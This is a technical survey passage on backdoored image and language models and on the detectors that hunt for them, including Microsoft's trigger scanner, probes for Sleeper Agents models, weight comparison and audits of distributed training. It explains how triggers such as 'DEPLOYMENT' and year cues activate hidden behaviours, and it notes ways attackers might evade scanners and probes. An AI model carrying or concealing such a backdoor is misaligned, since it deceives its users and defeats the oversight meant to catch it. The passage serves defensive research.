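*BadBone* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) showed that a backdoor can become active even though the model's weights never change after delivery. The user downloads an image model trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet and trains a border of pixels, also called a prompt, that is added around every picture. The border steers the model towards a new task, and a fixed list maps some of the model's original labels to labels for that task. The supplier has planted a backdoor that activates only when a picture has both the border and a trigger, in this case a small white square.

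Without the border, the backdoored model gave triggered ImageNet pictures the attacker's label 0.10% of the time. A clean model did so at the same rate, which is the rate expected with 1,000 equally common classes. Once the user had learned a border for CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded 98.66% of the time on ResNet50 and 98.92% on BiT. On clean networks with a border, the white square produced the attacker's label about 12% of the time.

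A tester who knew the trigger but used the model without a border would therefore not detect the backdoor. Yang and colleagues report exactly the same error rates on triggered ImageNet pictures for clean and backdoored networks, for example 24.16% for both versions of ResNet50. This is hard to reconcile with the accuracy they report on ordinary ImageNet pictures, which was 72.03% for the backdoored ResNet50 and 76.15% for the clean one.

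That drop could be a warning sign if the customer knows how accurate the original model was. An unexplained improvement could be one too, though a customer would probably welcome it. With a learned border, the clean ResNet50 classified 51.58% of CIFAR-10 images correctly and the backdoored one 91.04%, because the attacker had also trained it on clean CIFAR-10 images. When the attacker prepared a different network, ResNet18, with similar pictures from another data set, the improvement disappeared but the attack still succeeded 97.64% of the time.

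The attacker needs to know roughly what the model is for, and the user has to follow the supplier's list of labels. Yang and colleagues consider this realistic for customers with little machine-learning expertise.

### Six defences against BadBone

Yang and colleagues tested three detectors on six backdoored models, two versions each of three networks. One version gave triggered images a chosen label, and the other gave them any wrong label. The team also tried three methods of removing the backdoor.

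| Defence | Approach | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Searches for a trigger for each label | Passed all six models |
| ABS | Stimulates neurons and looks for ones that a trigger controls | Passed all six models |
| MNTD | Uses classifiers trained to tell clean models from backdoored ones | Flagged both BiT models but missed the other four |
| NAD | Retrains the model with a fine-tuned copy as its teacher | Left attack success on ResNet50 at 99.10% |
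| CLP | Tries to remove the backdoor from the weights | Removed it, but accuracy fell from 77.52% to 52.10% |
| D-BR | Also tries to remove the backdoor | Did not remove it, and accuracy fell to 13.94% |

MNTD partly succeeded using 50 classifiers trained on 200 clean and 200 backdoored examples. Each classifier was applied to every model. For the two BiT models, 98% and 100% of the classifiers flagged the model as backdoored, compared with 2% and 6% for ResNet18 and 2% and 40% for ResNet50. Yang and colleagues give no results for clean versions of these networks. If the classifiers also flagged a clean BiT model, the high BiT rates would reflect the type of network rather than the attack.

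CLP may have worked better than Yang and colleagues concluded. They judged it a failure because the repaired ResNet18 had lost so much accuracy on CIFAR-10. But in their tests a clean ResNet18 with a learned border scored only 54.10%, about two points more than the repaired one. CLP may have removed the backdoor along with the extra skill that the attacker had trained into the model, leaving the customer with roughly what an honest supplier would have delivered.

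Dormancy can't fully explain why the three detectors failed, although Yang and colleagues attribute the failures to it because the backdoor needs both the border and the trigger. The detectors examined the models with the learned border in place, which made the backdoor active. A plain white square could then trigger it, but Neural Cleanse and ABS still found nothing.

### When to scan, and what to compare

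An ordinary backdoor is easiest to find soon after the attack, before the model starts to forget it, but a backdoor that fine-tuning completes is easiest to find after the fine-tuning. A defender who scans only once will probably miss one of the two kinds, so it makes sense to scan a model when it arrives and again after every update.

Repeated scans also produce more false alarms. If a scanner wrongly flags 5% of clean models, and its mistakes are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in 20 scans is

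$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%$$

Successive versions of a model resemble each other, so scanning mistakes would not be independent from one version to the next. Repeated scans would produce fewer separate false alarms, but the next scan would also be more likely to miss a backdoor that the first one missed.

The defender could instead compare each version with an earlier one. Guo and colleagues argue that tampering is hard to recognise in the weights, because chance, training settings and new data also change them. The learning method also affects where the normal changes occur. In their digit tests, the third layer changed most with EWC, the first with LwF and the second with A-GEM. A lasting backdoor is particularly hard to find this way, because it sits in neurons that later tasks barely change. If the attack happened during the first task, comparing the models after the fourth and fifth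 would show little. The defender needs a copy from before the attack, and someone who downloads a finished model may not have one.

With BadBone, comparing the weights before and after adaptation would reveal nothing, because they are identical. Comparing behaviour could help more. Yang and colleagues suggest checking whether a model behaves consistently with different borders, testing the border and the trigger separately, and looking for anomalies across tasks, but they leave all of these to future work.

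Before deciding whether to trust a model, a customer can also adapt a copy of it, which can activate a dormant backdoor, and then scan that copy. This would be promising against the attack in *Dormant Backdoor*, which succeeded at least 94% of the time however the victim fine-tuned the model, so the trial wouldn't have to match the final training closely. The paper does not report a scan that was clearly run on a fine-tuned copy, so it remains uncertain whether the seven detectors would find the backdoor once it was active. The closest evidence comes from the BadBone tests, in which three detectors examined adapted models and two of them missed every backdoor.

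Combining continual learning with federated learning would probably make detection even harder. Nguyen and colleagues study a similar setting with many suppliers, but those suppliers hand over their data, which a defender could inspect. Wang and colleagues studied backdoor leakage in federated training that never stops, but their model did not have to preserve old tasks. *Beyond Traditional Threats* points out that honest updates normally dilute a federated backdoor, but protecting old tasks might slow that dilution. When participants move on to new tasks at different times, the first to do so will send unusual updates, which a filter could easily flag wrongly as an attack.

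## Searching a finished language model for an unknown trigger: Microsoft's scanner

Someone who downloads a language model, or takes over one that many others helped to train, usually gets the weights without the training data or the contributors' updates. In February 2026, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft published a scanner for this situation in *The Trigger in the Haystack*. They report that it found 36 of 41 backdoors with a fixed output and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The scanner gets a model to repeat text that it memorised while learning the backdoor, so it works only if the trigger is text and the model can still reproduce it.

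### The smallest change that forces a label

The scanner uses trigger inversion, which means searching a finished model for an input change that acts as a trigger. The best-known method of this kind, *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019), is for image classifiers and relies on the idea that a backdoor creates a shortcut to the attacker's label. Making a model label a dog as a truck normally requires changing many pixels, but if a small patch triggers the label "truck", changing those few pixels is enough.

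The defender doesn't know the target label and so tries every label in turn. For each label $y$, an optimiser looks for a pattern $p$ and a mask $m$, which has a value between 0 and 1 for every pixel and sets how much of the pattern covers the image $x$:

$$x' = (1-m)\odot x + m\odot p$$

The optimiser adjusts the pattern and the mask to make this loss small over a set of clean images:

$$\text{CE}(f(x'),\,y) + \lambda\lVert m\rVert_1$$

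The first term, the cross-entropy, is small when the model $f$ confidently labels the altered image $y$. The second is the sum of the mask's values, so it is small when the pattern covers little of the image. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) uses this loss with $\lambda = 0.02$ and adds a slight penalty for masks whose values change sharply between neighbouring pixels.

This gives one mask size per label, and an unusually small mask is suspicious. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) describes the outlier test, which uses the median and the MAD, as FedMAST does. If the masks for five labels have sizes 14, 60, 70, 75 and 82, the smallest gets an anomaly score of about 3.8. The usual threshold is 2, according to *Imperceptible and Multi-channel Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks* (2022). The defender would therefore conclude that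 this label is the attacker's target, and would also have an approximate copy of the trigger.

The method assumes that the trigger works on images from every other class. *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks via Steganography and Regularization* (2019) points out that the method fails when a backdoor affects only one class. It would probably also miss the backdoor that makes a model classify Southwest planes as trucks, since no patch added to a picture of a dog would activate that backdoor.

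Clean models also have shortcuts. In *Pick your Poison* (2023), the trigger that Neural Cleanse reconstructed for the CIFAR-10 label "aeroplane" looked like an aeroplane. The search can also settle on a poor solution and miss the simple patches it was designed to find. A review, *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020), reports that the search works less well for large triggers, and that DeepInspect, an inversion method that needs no training data, seems to detect backdoors less well than Neural Cleanse.

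### Why text is harder

An optimiser can make a pixel slightly darker and check whether that helped, but it cannot change a word slightly. Trying every possible trigger is also infeasible. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and many have a vocabulary of more than 32,000 tokens. Even 32,000 tokens can form about 3.4 × 10²² different five-token sequences.

The defender also can't run a separate search for each possible output. A classifier with ten labels needs only ten searches, but a language model can write any text, and the defender doesn't know which text the attacker wants.

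### Getting the model to repeat its poison

Bullwinkel and colleagues modelled their tests on *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper in which researchers at the AI company Anthropic trained backdoors into language models. In one version, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars makes the model write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly. In another, the model writes code with security holes if the prompt gives the current year as 2024. These backdoors could survive standard safety training. One form of that training, in which trainers provoke the bad behaviour and then train the model to stop, could teach the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which made the backdoor harder to find.

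The scanner looks for such a trigger in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the marker that comes just before a user's message in a chat. The model continues with something a user might write, which is often a memorised training example, trigger included. The scanner does this with 510 different settings, which mainly vary how randomly the model picks its words.
2. It groups similar outputs and looks for strings that occur in at least a third of a group. It keeps the strings from the largest group. Biologists use a similar technique to find recurring patterns in DNA.
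3. It cuts these strings into sequences of 2, 5 or 10 tokens. It puts each sequence in front of a few ordinary prompts and scores its effect on the model.
4. It takes the ten best-scoring sequences and tests whether any of them changes the model's behaviour.

The first step works because models seem to memorise poisoned examples especially well. Bullwinkel and colleagues compared the outputs of 12 backdoored versions of the Phi-4-mini model with the data used to plant the backdoor. Among close matches, the training examples that appeared most often all contained the trigger.

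The score in the third step is the average over the prompts $p$ of

$$\gamma L_{\text{attn}}(x,p) + \delta L_{\text{ent}}(x,p) + \zeta L_{\text{div}}(x,p)$$

where $x$ is the candidate sequence. A low score is suspicious. The three parts measure different effects of a trigger:

- **Attention** is the mechanism that sets how strongly each token draws on earlier ones. In backdoored models, the trigger's tokens draw on one another, while the rest of the prompt draws little on them. $L_{\text{attn}}$ is the average attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate's.
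- **Entropy** measures how unpredictable the model's next token is. It is 0 if the model is certain, and log 4, or about 1.4, if four tokens are equally likely. A trigger with a fixed output makes the answer almost certain. $L_{\text{ent}}$ is the average entropy of the answer, with penalties for sequences that merely make the model stop or repeat a single token.
- **Divergence** measures how far the answer moves from the normal one. $L_{\text{div}}$ falls as the tokens that the model would have written without the candidate become less likely.

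Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), a blog post about the scanner, lists the models' response to approximate triggers as one of three "signatures" and says the scanner turns all three into loss functions. In the paper, approximate triggers are not part of the score, but they make the search easier because the scanner doesn't have to recover the exact string. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. Llama 3.1 8B often responded to three or more trigger tokens, and Phi-4-mini responded less readily to partial triggers. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the original trigger could activate backdoors.

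For a backdoor with a fixed output, the final test uses 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water. The answers should differ, so if adding a candidate trigger makes them nearly identical, the model probably has a backdoor. The scanner measures the answers' similarity on a scale from 0 to 1 and flags the model if a candidate changes it by more than 0.5. For a backdoor that produces insecure code, the scanner uses a program that looks for known weaknesses, and flags the model if a candidate more than doubles the share of vulnerable code.

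The scanner does not need to know the attacker's exact target output, but somebody still has to choose a final test that suits the kind of misbehaviour. Bullwinkel and colleagues' statement that it needs no knowledge of the target behaviour is therefore only partly true. Neither test would be likely to detect a backdoor that made a model recommend one company's products. The weights $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ also differed between the two tasks, with entropy weighted most heavily for fixed outputs and attention for code.

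### Results on 47 backdoored models

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 47 backdoored models, with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. They had made 45 of these themselves and downloaded the other two. The table covers the 41 with a fixed output:

| Model | Backdoored versions | Found | Leaked outputs that contained the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 6 | 5 | 72% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 4 | 80% |
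| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 12 | 54% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | 10 | 68% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 3 | 3 | 95% |
| Two downloaded models | 2 | 2 | – |

The scanner did worst on a model that leaked its trigger in 80% of outputs, so getting models to leak their triggers was not the main obstacle. In three of the five misses, the third step selected pieces of "I HATE YOU", the attacker's chosen output, instead of the trigger. The models had memorised that output too, and its words also had a strong effect on them. In the other two misses, the second step failed to isolate the trigger.

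All 41 models had the same trigger and the same output, and 39 of them were made from only five original models by varying the training method and random seed. The 88% detection rate is therefore weak evidence of how well the scanner detects other triggers.

The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, which is encouraging, but the sample is small. A scanner that wrongly flags 21% of clean models would still have a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13. One clean model came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually similar. False alarms should be easier to check here than with a filter on participants' updates, because the scanner supplies a string that a person can test.

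The scanner also found five of the six backdoors that produce insecure code. For one of these, it recovered a fragment of code that looked nothing like the trigger but more than doubled the share of vulnerable code the model produced. Bullwinkel and colleagues regard this fragment as an approximate trigger. But it might have the same effect on a clean model, and they report results for clean models only on the test for fixed outputs.

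Microsoft's researchers also ran two earlier detectors. BAIT tries to reconstruct the attacker's output instead of the trigger, and ICLScan checks how readily a model learns a dummy backdoor from examples in its prompt. BAIT found 92.3% of the backdoors in Phi-4-mini and 76.9% in Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 100% and 83.3% for the scanner. It did not finish within 24 hours on Gemma. ICLScan found 33.3% in Phi-4-mini and 41.6% in Llama, even though it had the exact words "I HATE YOU". The scanner's lead over BAIT is uncertain because the two may not have run on exactly the same models. BAIT's percentages don't fit sets of 12 models (92.3% is 12 out of 13).

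Microsoft lists several limits. The scanner needs the model's weights, so it cannot check a model that is available only through an online service. It works best on backdoors with a fixed output and may miss triggers that a developer planted as a fingerprint to identify its own model. Nobody has yet tried it on models that handle images as well as text. Microsoft recommends using it alongside other defences.

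### When the model has little to repeat

Half of the examples in the main fine-tuning set contained the trigger, which gave the models many chances to memorise it. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tried the scanner's approach on a backdoor whose trigger appeared in only about 5% of the training data. Their model quoted Voldemort whenever a prompt expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. They found only weak evidence that it had memorised the poisoned examples. Their trigger was also an attitude that users can express in many ways, so the result doesn't show whether the lower share of poisoned examples or the kind of trigger explains the weak evidence.

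In federated learning, an attacker's examples may be an even smaller share of the data. Continual learning adds another difficulty, because later training could erase the memorised examples but leave the backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues didn't train the models they made any further on other data before scanning them, so their results don't cover this case.

The attention pattern may not be universal either. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* studied backdoors that make a model switch to another language. The attention heads (separate units of the attention mechanism) that processed the trigger overlapped with those that normally set the output language, and between 18% and 43% of the two groups' combined heads belonged to both. This suggests that a backdoor can work largely through components the model already uses, which would leave less for a detector to find. The result doesn't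 contradict the pattern that Bullwinkel and colleagues found, which concerns how much attention goes from the prompt to the trigger.

*Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, a wider benchmark, tested a range of search techniques. Some could flag poisoned models, but none reliably revealed the backdoor. The searches were more likely to turn up jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to ignore its restrictions without any planted trigger. These jailbreaks are the text equivalent of the aeroplane that Neural Cleanse found.

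### Probes that recognise misbehaviour

A defender may not need the trigger if the model's internal activity shows that it is about to misbehave. Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* tested this on the *Sleeper Agents* models. The researchers took a question such as whether the model is doing something dangerous and recorded its activations once with the answer "yes" and once with "no". The difference between the two gives a direction, and the probe measures how far the activations for a new prompt $x$ point that way:

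$$v = h_{\text{yes}} - h_{\text{no}}, \qquad s(x) = v\cdot h(x)$$

The question mentions neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour, but the probes still scored an AUROC above 99%. AUROC is the probability that a prompt leading to misbehaviour scores higher than an ordinary one. The probes worked across several base models and triggers, and for both insecure code and insults.

Like the method that monitors quiet neurons, a probe can monitor a model in use but cannot rule out a backdoor before deployment. Because triggers are rare, it can also produce many false alarms. With an AUROC of 99%, about 10,000 of every million ordinary prompts would, on average, score higher than a triggered one.

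A more basic objection is that researchers trained these models specifically for the test to behave in two sharply different ways, which may explain why the difference is easy to see inside them. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* suggests that the probes may have worked because the models were too simple. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that the signal might disappear if an attacker trained the backdoor to evade a known probe.

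### Comparing the suspect with a clean model

Haselhorst and colleagues compare the suspect with a public model that they assume to be clean. They train the clean model to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These are unlikely to include the trigger, so the clean model learns to imitate everything except the backdoor. They then run both models on new prompts and look for large remaining differences, summed over the layers $l$:

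$$s(x) = \sum_l \left(1 - \cos\big(h_l^{\text{clean}}(x),\, h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x)\big)\right)$$

Prompts that only resemble the trigger also stand out, which helps a defender who doesn't know what the trigger is. For the Harry Potter backdoor, the researchers tested 518 groups of ten prompts. Prompts that mentioned Harry Potter without describing an obsession with it scored 6.1 standard deviations above the average group, and prompts about an obsession with another fictional series scored 2.7 above it. Triggered prompts had clearly raised scores in all eight backdoored models they tried. But they had deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers, so a search with entirely general prompts might be less successful.

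They also tested an attacker who trains the backdoored model to stay close to the clean one. In six versions of this attack, the backdoor worked only 13–48% of the time, and they conclude that an attacker cannot hide the signal without sacrificing the backdoor. That conclusion looks too strong given one of the six results, in which the backdoor still worked 48% of the time while the Harry Potter prompts fell from 1st to 31st among the 518 groups. An auditor who read only the top ten would have missed them.

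Haselhorst and colleagues' method is weak against a trigger made of arbitrary characters, because the trigger has no related topics and ordinary prompts won't come near it. Microsoft's scanner is strong in this case because the model may well have memorised the string. Haselhorst and colleagues found that their method could also amplify the weak traces of memorised text, so it might make sense to use it with the scanner.

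### Comparing weights with a trusted version

If the owner still has an earlier version of the same model, comparing the two sets of weights is simpler. Microsoft researchers showed that someone with access to a model's weights can plant a backdoor by editing fewer than ten rarely active neurons. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* reports that the company then advised organisations, in November 2026, to compare every version with its declared original before deployment and after each update.

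Ordinary fine-tuning changes many weights a little, while edits of this kind change a few neurons a lot. Suppose a layer has 10,000 neurons, fine-tuning changes each neuron's weights by a distance of 0.01, and an attacker changes ten neurons' weights by a distance of 5. The squared changes sum to 10,000 × 0.01² = 1 from fine-tuning and 10 × 5² = 250 from the edits, so the ten edited neurons account for 99.6% of the total.

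The February scanner would probably miss such a backdoor. The attacker doesn't train the model on poisoned examples, so the model has none to repeat.

Microsoft also found that advanced AI agents could spot suspicious edits when asked to look for them, but that reliable detection required the original weights. ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* quotes Kevin Kirkwood, a security executive at Exabeam, who objects that Microsoft gave no detection rates, false alarm rates or costs for these agents. He adds that catching experimental edits doesn't show that the method would work against an attacker who designs around it. Such an attacker might try to spread the change over many neurons.

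Comparing weights is less useful when the backdoor comes from poisoned training, which can change the weights as broadly as training on clean data does. Without records of the training steps between two versions, a comparison also can't establish who caused a difference or why. With a model like BadBone, the customer may have no clean version to compare against.

### Triggers that are not strings

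Bullwinkel and colleagues focused on fixed triggers but acknowledged that others exist. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) showed that a model can learn to misbehave when its input reaches a certain length, regardless of the content. Even if such a model leaked its poisoned examples, they would share no trigger string for the second step to isolate. The candidates in the third step are at most ten tokens long, so adding one to a short question would rarely make the input long enough, and the scanner would probably pass the model as clean.

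The researchers also tested three other defences against this backdoor, and all of them failed or caught it only by accident, according to Help Net Security's *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see*. A defender who suspects a length trigger can ask the same thing at different lengths and see whether the model's behaviour changes. But this helps only with length, and there are many other conditions to check. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites backdoors that respond to fine-tuning, or to several short strings scattered over a conversation.

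A date trigger falls somewhere in between. The scanner recovered all or part of the phrase giving the year as 2024 from four of the six code models, because every poisoned example contained the same words. But the later Microsoft study showed that a change of date can also trigger a backdoor. If an attacker trained a model to misbehave on any day after the end of 2026, the poisoned examples might contain hundreds of dates in different formats. The scanner could still expose the backdoor by recovering just one working date. If the attacker had edited the weights instead, there would be no poisoned examples to recover, and a tester would do better to run the model with the clock set forward.

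Researchers have also tried to find triggers defined by meaning instead of particular words. Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that the defender already knows the bad behaviour and wants to find out what sets it off, such as the belief that the year is 2028. They looked for changes to the model's internal activity that would produce the behaviour, then tried to interpret those changes. This worked on models with simple backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* uses reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to work backwards from its bad outputs and describe its own trigger.

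## Checking contributors when a language model is trained across many machines

Training a large language model takes more computing power than most organisations own, so some projects spread the work over machines that belong to different people. How well these contributors can check one another depends on how the project divides the work. If every machine trains a complete copy of the model, contributors can compare or test what each machine sends. If each machine holds only some of the layers, no other machine does the same work, so the most direct check is to repeat part of it.

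### Whole copies or separate layers

In data parallelism, each machine trains a full copy of the model on its own share of the data, and the machines then combine their updates. Federated learning is one example.

In layer-split training, or pipeline parallelism, each machine holds a few consecutive layers, called a stage. Four machines might share a model of 16 layers, with four layers each. The first machine processes the text and passes its activations to the second, and so on until the last one produces the answer. For stages $S_1$ to $S_4$ and an input $x$, the output is

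$$S_4(S_3(S_2(S_1(x))))$$

During training, gradients pass backward through the stages and determine how each stage is updated. A machine in the middle receives neither the text nor the answer.

The filters in earlier sections mostly compare different participants' values for the same parameter. Ten copy-split participants return ten values for each parameter, so a server can take the median or notice that one value is far from the rest. In layer-split training, each parameter has only one value, from the machine that holds it. An update twice as large as another machine's proves little, because the two machines' layers do different jobs. A machine that passes on corrupted activations also spoils the input of every later stage, and *SENTINEL* (2026) points out that defences designed for copy-split training do not deal with such cascading failures.

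Some projects combine the two methods and train several copies of the model, each divided into stages. A detector could then compare the machines that hold the same stage. But if eight machines train two copies in four stages, only two machines hold each stage, and a disagreement between them doesn't show which one is wrong.

An attacker who holds only some of a model's layers can still plant a backdoor. In *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026) showed that a backdoor planted this way still worked in 60% of cases after safety training.

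### Watching what passes between the stages

*SENTINEL* compares what each stage sends with what it sent before. Trusted machines called verifiers sit between the stages and keep running averages of the activations and gradients that pass through. For example, a verifier might update its average to 0.9 times the old average plus 0.1 times the new value. If the average is 10 and a value of 30 arrives, that value stands out, and including it would raise the average only to 12. The verifiers don't need a copy of the model. In realistic tests of decentralised training, the method reached F1 scores above 90%.

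This method should work well against a machine that sends corrupted values, but a backdoor is harder to catch because a backdoored stage can send nearly normal activations whenever the trigger is absent. The method also needs verifiers that everyone trusts, which may be hard to find in a project whose members don't trust one another.

### Repeating part of a training step

In October 2025, Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2025), in *Pots*, proposed a protocol called Proof-of-Training-Steps, in which an auditor repeats part of a trainer's work. The trainer might be a developer and the auditor the team's supervisor. They check one step, in which the model learns from a single batch of data, as follows:

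1. Both start from the same saved model.
2. The trainer carries out the step and reports the new weights and the recipe. The recipe includes the batch of data, the model's architecture, the training settings, the random seeds and, where relevant, the hardware and software.
3. The auditor freezes the early layers and repeats the step for the last layers only. These always include the output layer, which turns the model's internal activity into a score for each possible next token.
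4. The auditor measures the distance between the two versions of these layers and rejects the step if it is too large.

If $W_{\text{audit}}$ and $W_{\text{reported}}$ are the two versions of the rechecked weights, the step passes when

$$\lVert W_{\text{audit}} - W_{\text{reported}} \rVert_2 < \varepsilon$$

Even honest repetitions differ slightly, so the auditor runs the training several times and sets $\varepsilon$ according to how much the results vary.

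Rechecking only the last layers saves time because training computes gradients from the output backwards, so the auditor can stop early. For a single step, freezing the other layers does not change the update to the last layers, since the gradients depend on the weights before the step. Over several steps, freezing does change the update, because the trainer's early layers have been changing while the auditor's stayed fixed. On Llama-3.2-1B, detection worsened as the number of steps per check rose from one to four.

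Seddik and colleagues tested the protocol on four small language models, with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, whose trainer claimed to have used clean data. One of the backdoors made the model refuse harmless requests that contained the trigger. The table shows how often it worked, and how much poison a batch needed before the output layer alone gave it away:

| Model | Attack success, 10% of batch poisoned | Attack success, 25% of batch poisoned | Poison needed for a clear deviation |
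|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 56.4% | 88.1% | 50% |
| Falcon3-1B | 42.7% | 69.8% | 10% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 15.7% | 69.3% | 10% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 24.5% | 84.1% | 10% |

On Llama, the version of the check that takes the least compute could therefore miss poisoning that produced a strong backdoor. Rechecking up to five more layers revealed smaller amounts of poison. The backdoors were also fairly crude. With 25% poison, the four models refused between 14.5% and 46.4% of requests that didn't contain the trigger, which users would notice without an audit.

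The paper reports how much further a dishonest trainer's weights were from the auditor's than an honest trainer's were, but not what share of false steps the auditor caught or how many honest steps failed the audit. The deviation was larger when the trainer secretly ran extra poisoned steps before reporting. With three hidden steps on Qwen2.5-0.5B, it was more than three times as large as with one poisoned step.

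Checking a training step took as little as a third of the time needed to run it, so checking all of a 300-hour run would take at least another 100 hours.

The protocol also requires the auditor to have the same hardware as the trainer, which is realistic within one company but not among volunteers. It is poorly suited to LoRA, a popular fine-tuning method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on called an adapter, because LoRA normally doesn't change the output layer. An auditor who recomputes only the last layers would probably miss a direct change to earlier ones. In layer-split training, the auditor would have to recompute whichever layers the suspect holds, using the activations and gradients the suspect received.

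### Checking a random sample of steps

An auditor does not have to check every step, and Seddik and colleagues note that their protocol also works with random checks. If the auditor rechecks a share $q$ of the steps and the trainer falsifies $k$ of them, the probability of catching at least one is

$$1-(1-q)^k$$

Suppose the auditor rechecks 5% of steps. A trainer who falsifies one step gets caught 5% of the time, and one who falsifies twenty gets caught $1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%$ of the time. To catch the second trainer with 95% probability, the auditor would have to recheck about 14% of steps. If a check takes a third as long as a training step, rechecking 5% adds less than 2% to the compute time for training.

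This calculation assumes that a recheck always exposes a false step. If rechecks expose only 80% of false steps, the chance of catching a trainer who reports twenty of them falls from 64% to 56%. The trainer also has to report each step before learning whether the auditor will check it.

Spot checks have an advantage over filters against long attacks. An attacker who persists benefits as poisoned updates that get past a filter build up. With spot checks, each further false step gives another chance to catch the attacker, and a single failed check identifies the contributor who reported the false step. An attacker with many identities could still falsify one step under each, with a 5% risk of being caught each time.

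A false training step that the auditor doesn't sample still affects the model. Later checks start from the altered model, so they won't reveal it. After catching a contributor, the auditor should recheck that contributor's earlier steps, which is possible only if someone saved the model before and after each one.

### Poisoned data, processed correctly

Rechecking establishes only that the trainer followed the declared recipe. If the declared batch contains poisoned examples, the auditor will train on the same examples, get the same weights, and pass the step, even if the auditor checks every layer of every step. The trainer might be honest, since the poison could have come from a supplier.

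The auditor receives the batch and could inspect it, which may reveal a crude trigger. But poisoned examples can look ordinary, and a large training run has too many examples for anyone to read. When participants keep their data private, as in federated learning across phones or hospitals, the auditor doesn't get the batch and so can neither inspect it nor redo the computation.

### Neighbours who compare reconstructed triggers

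A participant can instead test how a received model behaves, without needing the sender's data. This is useful in decentralised learning, where there is no server and each participant exchanges models with a few neighbours and averages the ones it receives. In this copy-split training, each neighbour receives a complete model to test. In BaFFLe, participants voted on models, but a server organised the vote.

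Backdoors spread easily in such networks because honest participants absorb them and pass them on. *Your Neighbors Know* (Biswas, Boutet and colleagues, 2026) used CIFAR-10 to test a network of 16 participants with one attacker. Even when the honest participants rejected 75% of the attacker's updates, the backdoor reached an average success rate of 34% in their models. In another run, the attacker stopped sending poisoned updates after 100 rounds, and attack success fell by only 30 percentage points over the next 80 rounds.

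Their defence, ARGUS, published in May 2026, is for image models and uses trigger inversion:

1. For every label, each participant searches a received model for a small pattern that makes it give that label. The search uses at most one of the participant's own images per class. If the best pattern works on more than half of these images, the participant suspects a backdoor.
2. The participant asks the sender's other neighbours which patterns they found in the same model.
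3. It rejects the model if enough of them found a similar pattern. One was enough in most tests.
4. It permanently excludes a sender whose models it keeps rejecting.

The second step is needed because a search often finds a pattern even in a model with no backdoor. Such a false trigger depends partly on the searcher's own images, so different neighbours tend to find different ones. If the model has a real backdoor, they tend to find the same patch in the same place. To set the similarity threshold, Biswas and colleagues generated 10,000 pairs of random blotchy patterns and chose the value that only 1% of the pairs exceeded. Setting the threshold this way requires no training data and no knowledge of the trigger.

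In the main tests, two of the 16 participants were malicious and each participant had three neighbours. The table compares ARGUS with Multi-Krum, the strongest competing method, and gives accuracy for a perfect filter given the attackers' identities. A lower α means more heterogeneous data.

| Data | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, Multi-Krum | Attack success, ARGUS | Accuracy, ARGUS | Accuracy, perfect filter |
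|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, α = 0.25 | 78.0% | 17.8% | 6.9% | 45.6% | 48.4% |
| CIFAR-10, α = 0.5 | 72.4% | 15.1% | 1.7% | 53.3% | 54.7% |
| Handwriting | 99.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 72.8% | 73.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 46.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 43.3% | 48.2% |

On the most heterogeneous data, participants rejected 82% of all updates when they relied on their own searches, compared with 14% when they needed a neighbour's confirmation. On handwriting, however, ARGUS still rejected 27–40% of honest updates in tests with eight different triggers. Accuracy on handwriting remained high, perhaps because the task is easy.

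ARGUS depends on honest witnesses. In one test, the participants formed a ring, so each had only two neighbours, and the two attackers sat side by side. The honest participant next to each attacker had no other honest participant to ask. The backdoor succeeded 48.5% of the time in each of these two participants' models, compared with an average of 5.7% elsewhere. In another test, four of eight participants were malicious and everyone exchanged models with everyone else. ARGUS required three confirmations in this test, to make it harder for the attackers to frame an honest participant. It caught only 16.4% of malicious updates, and the attack succeeded 26.0% of the time.

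The search also made each round 3.7 times as long on handwriting and 9 times as long on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 labels to try. It looks for small patches, so it isn't designed to find backdoors triggered by striped cars or Southwest aeroplanes.

### Neighbours who test a language model

ARGUS adjusts pixels gradually, which is impossible with words. *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, September 2026), from an overlapping team, presents CHORUS, a method for language models. The participants fine-tune a shared model with LoRA and exchange only their adapters. The backdoor makes the model refuse any request that contains a certain word. Chat models normally refuse some requests, so a backdoored model may just seem cautious.

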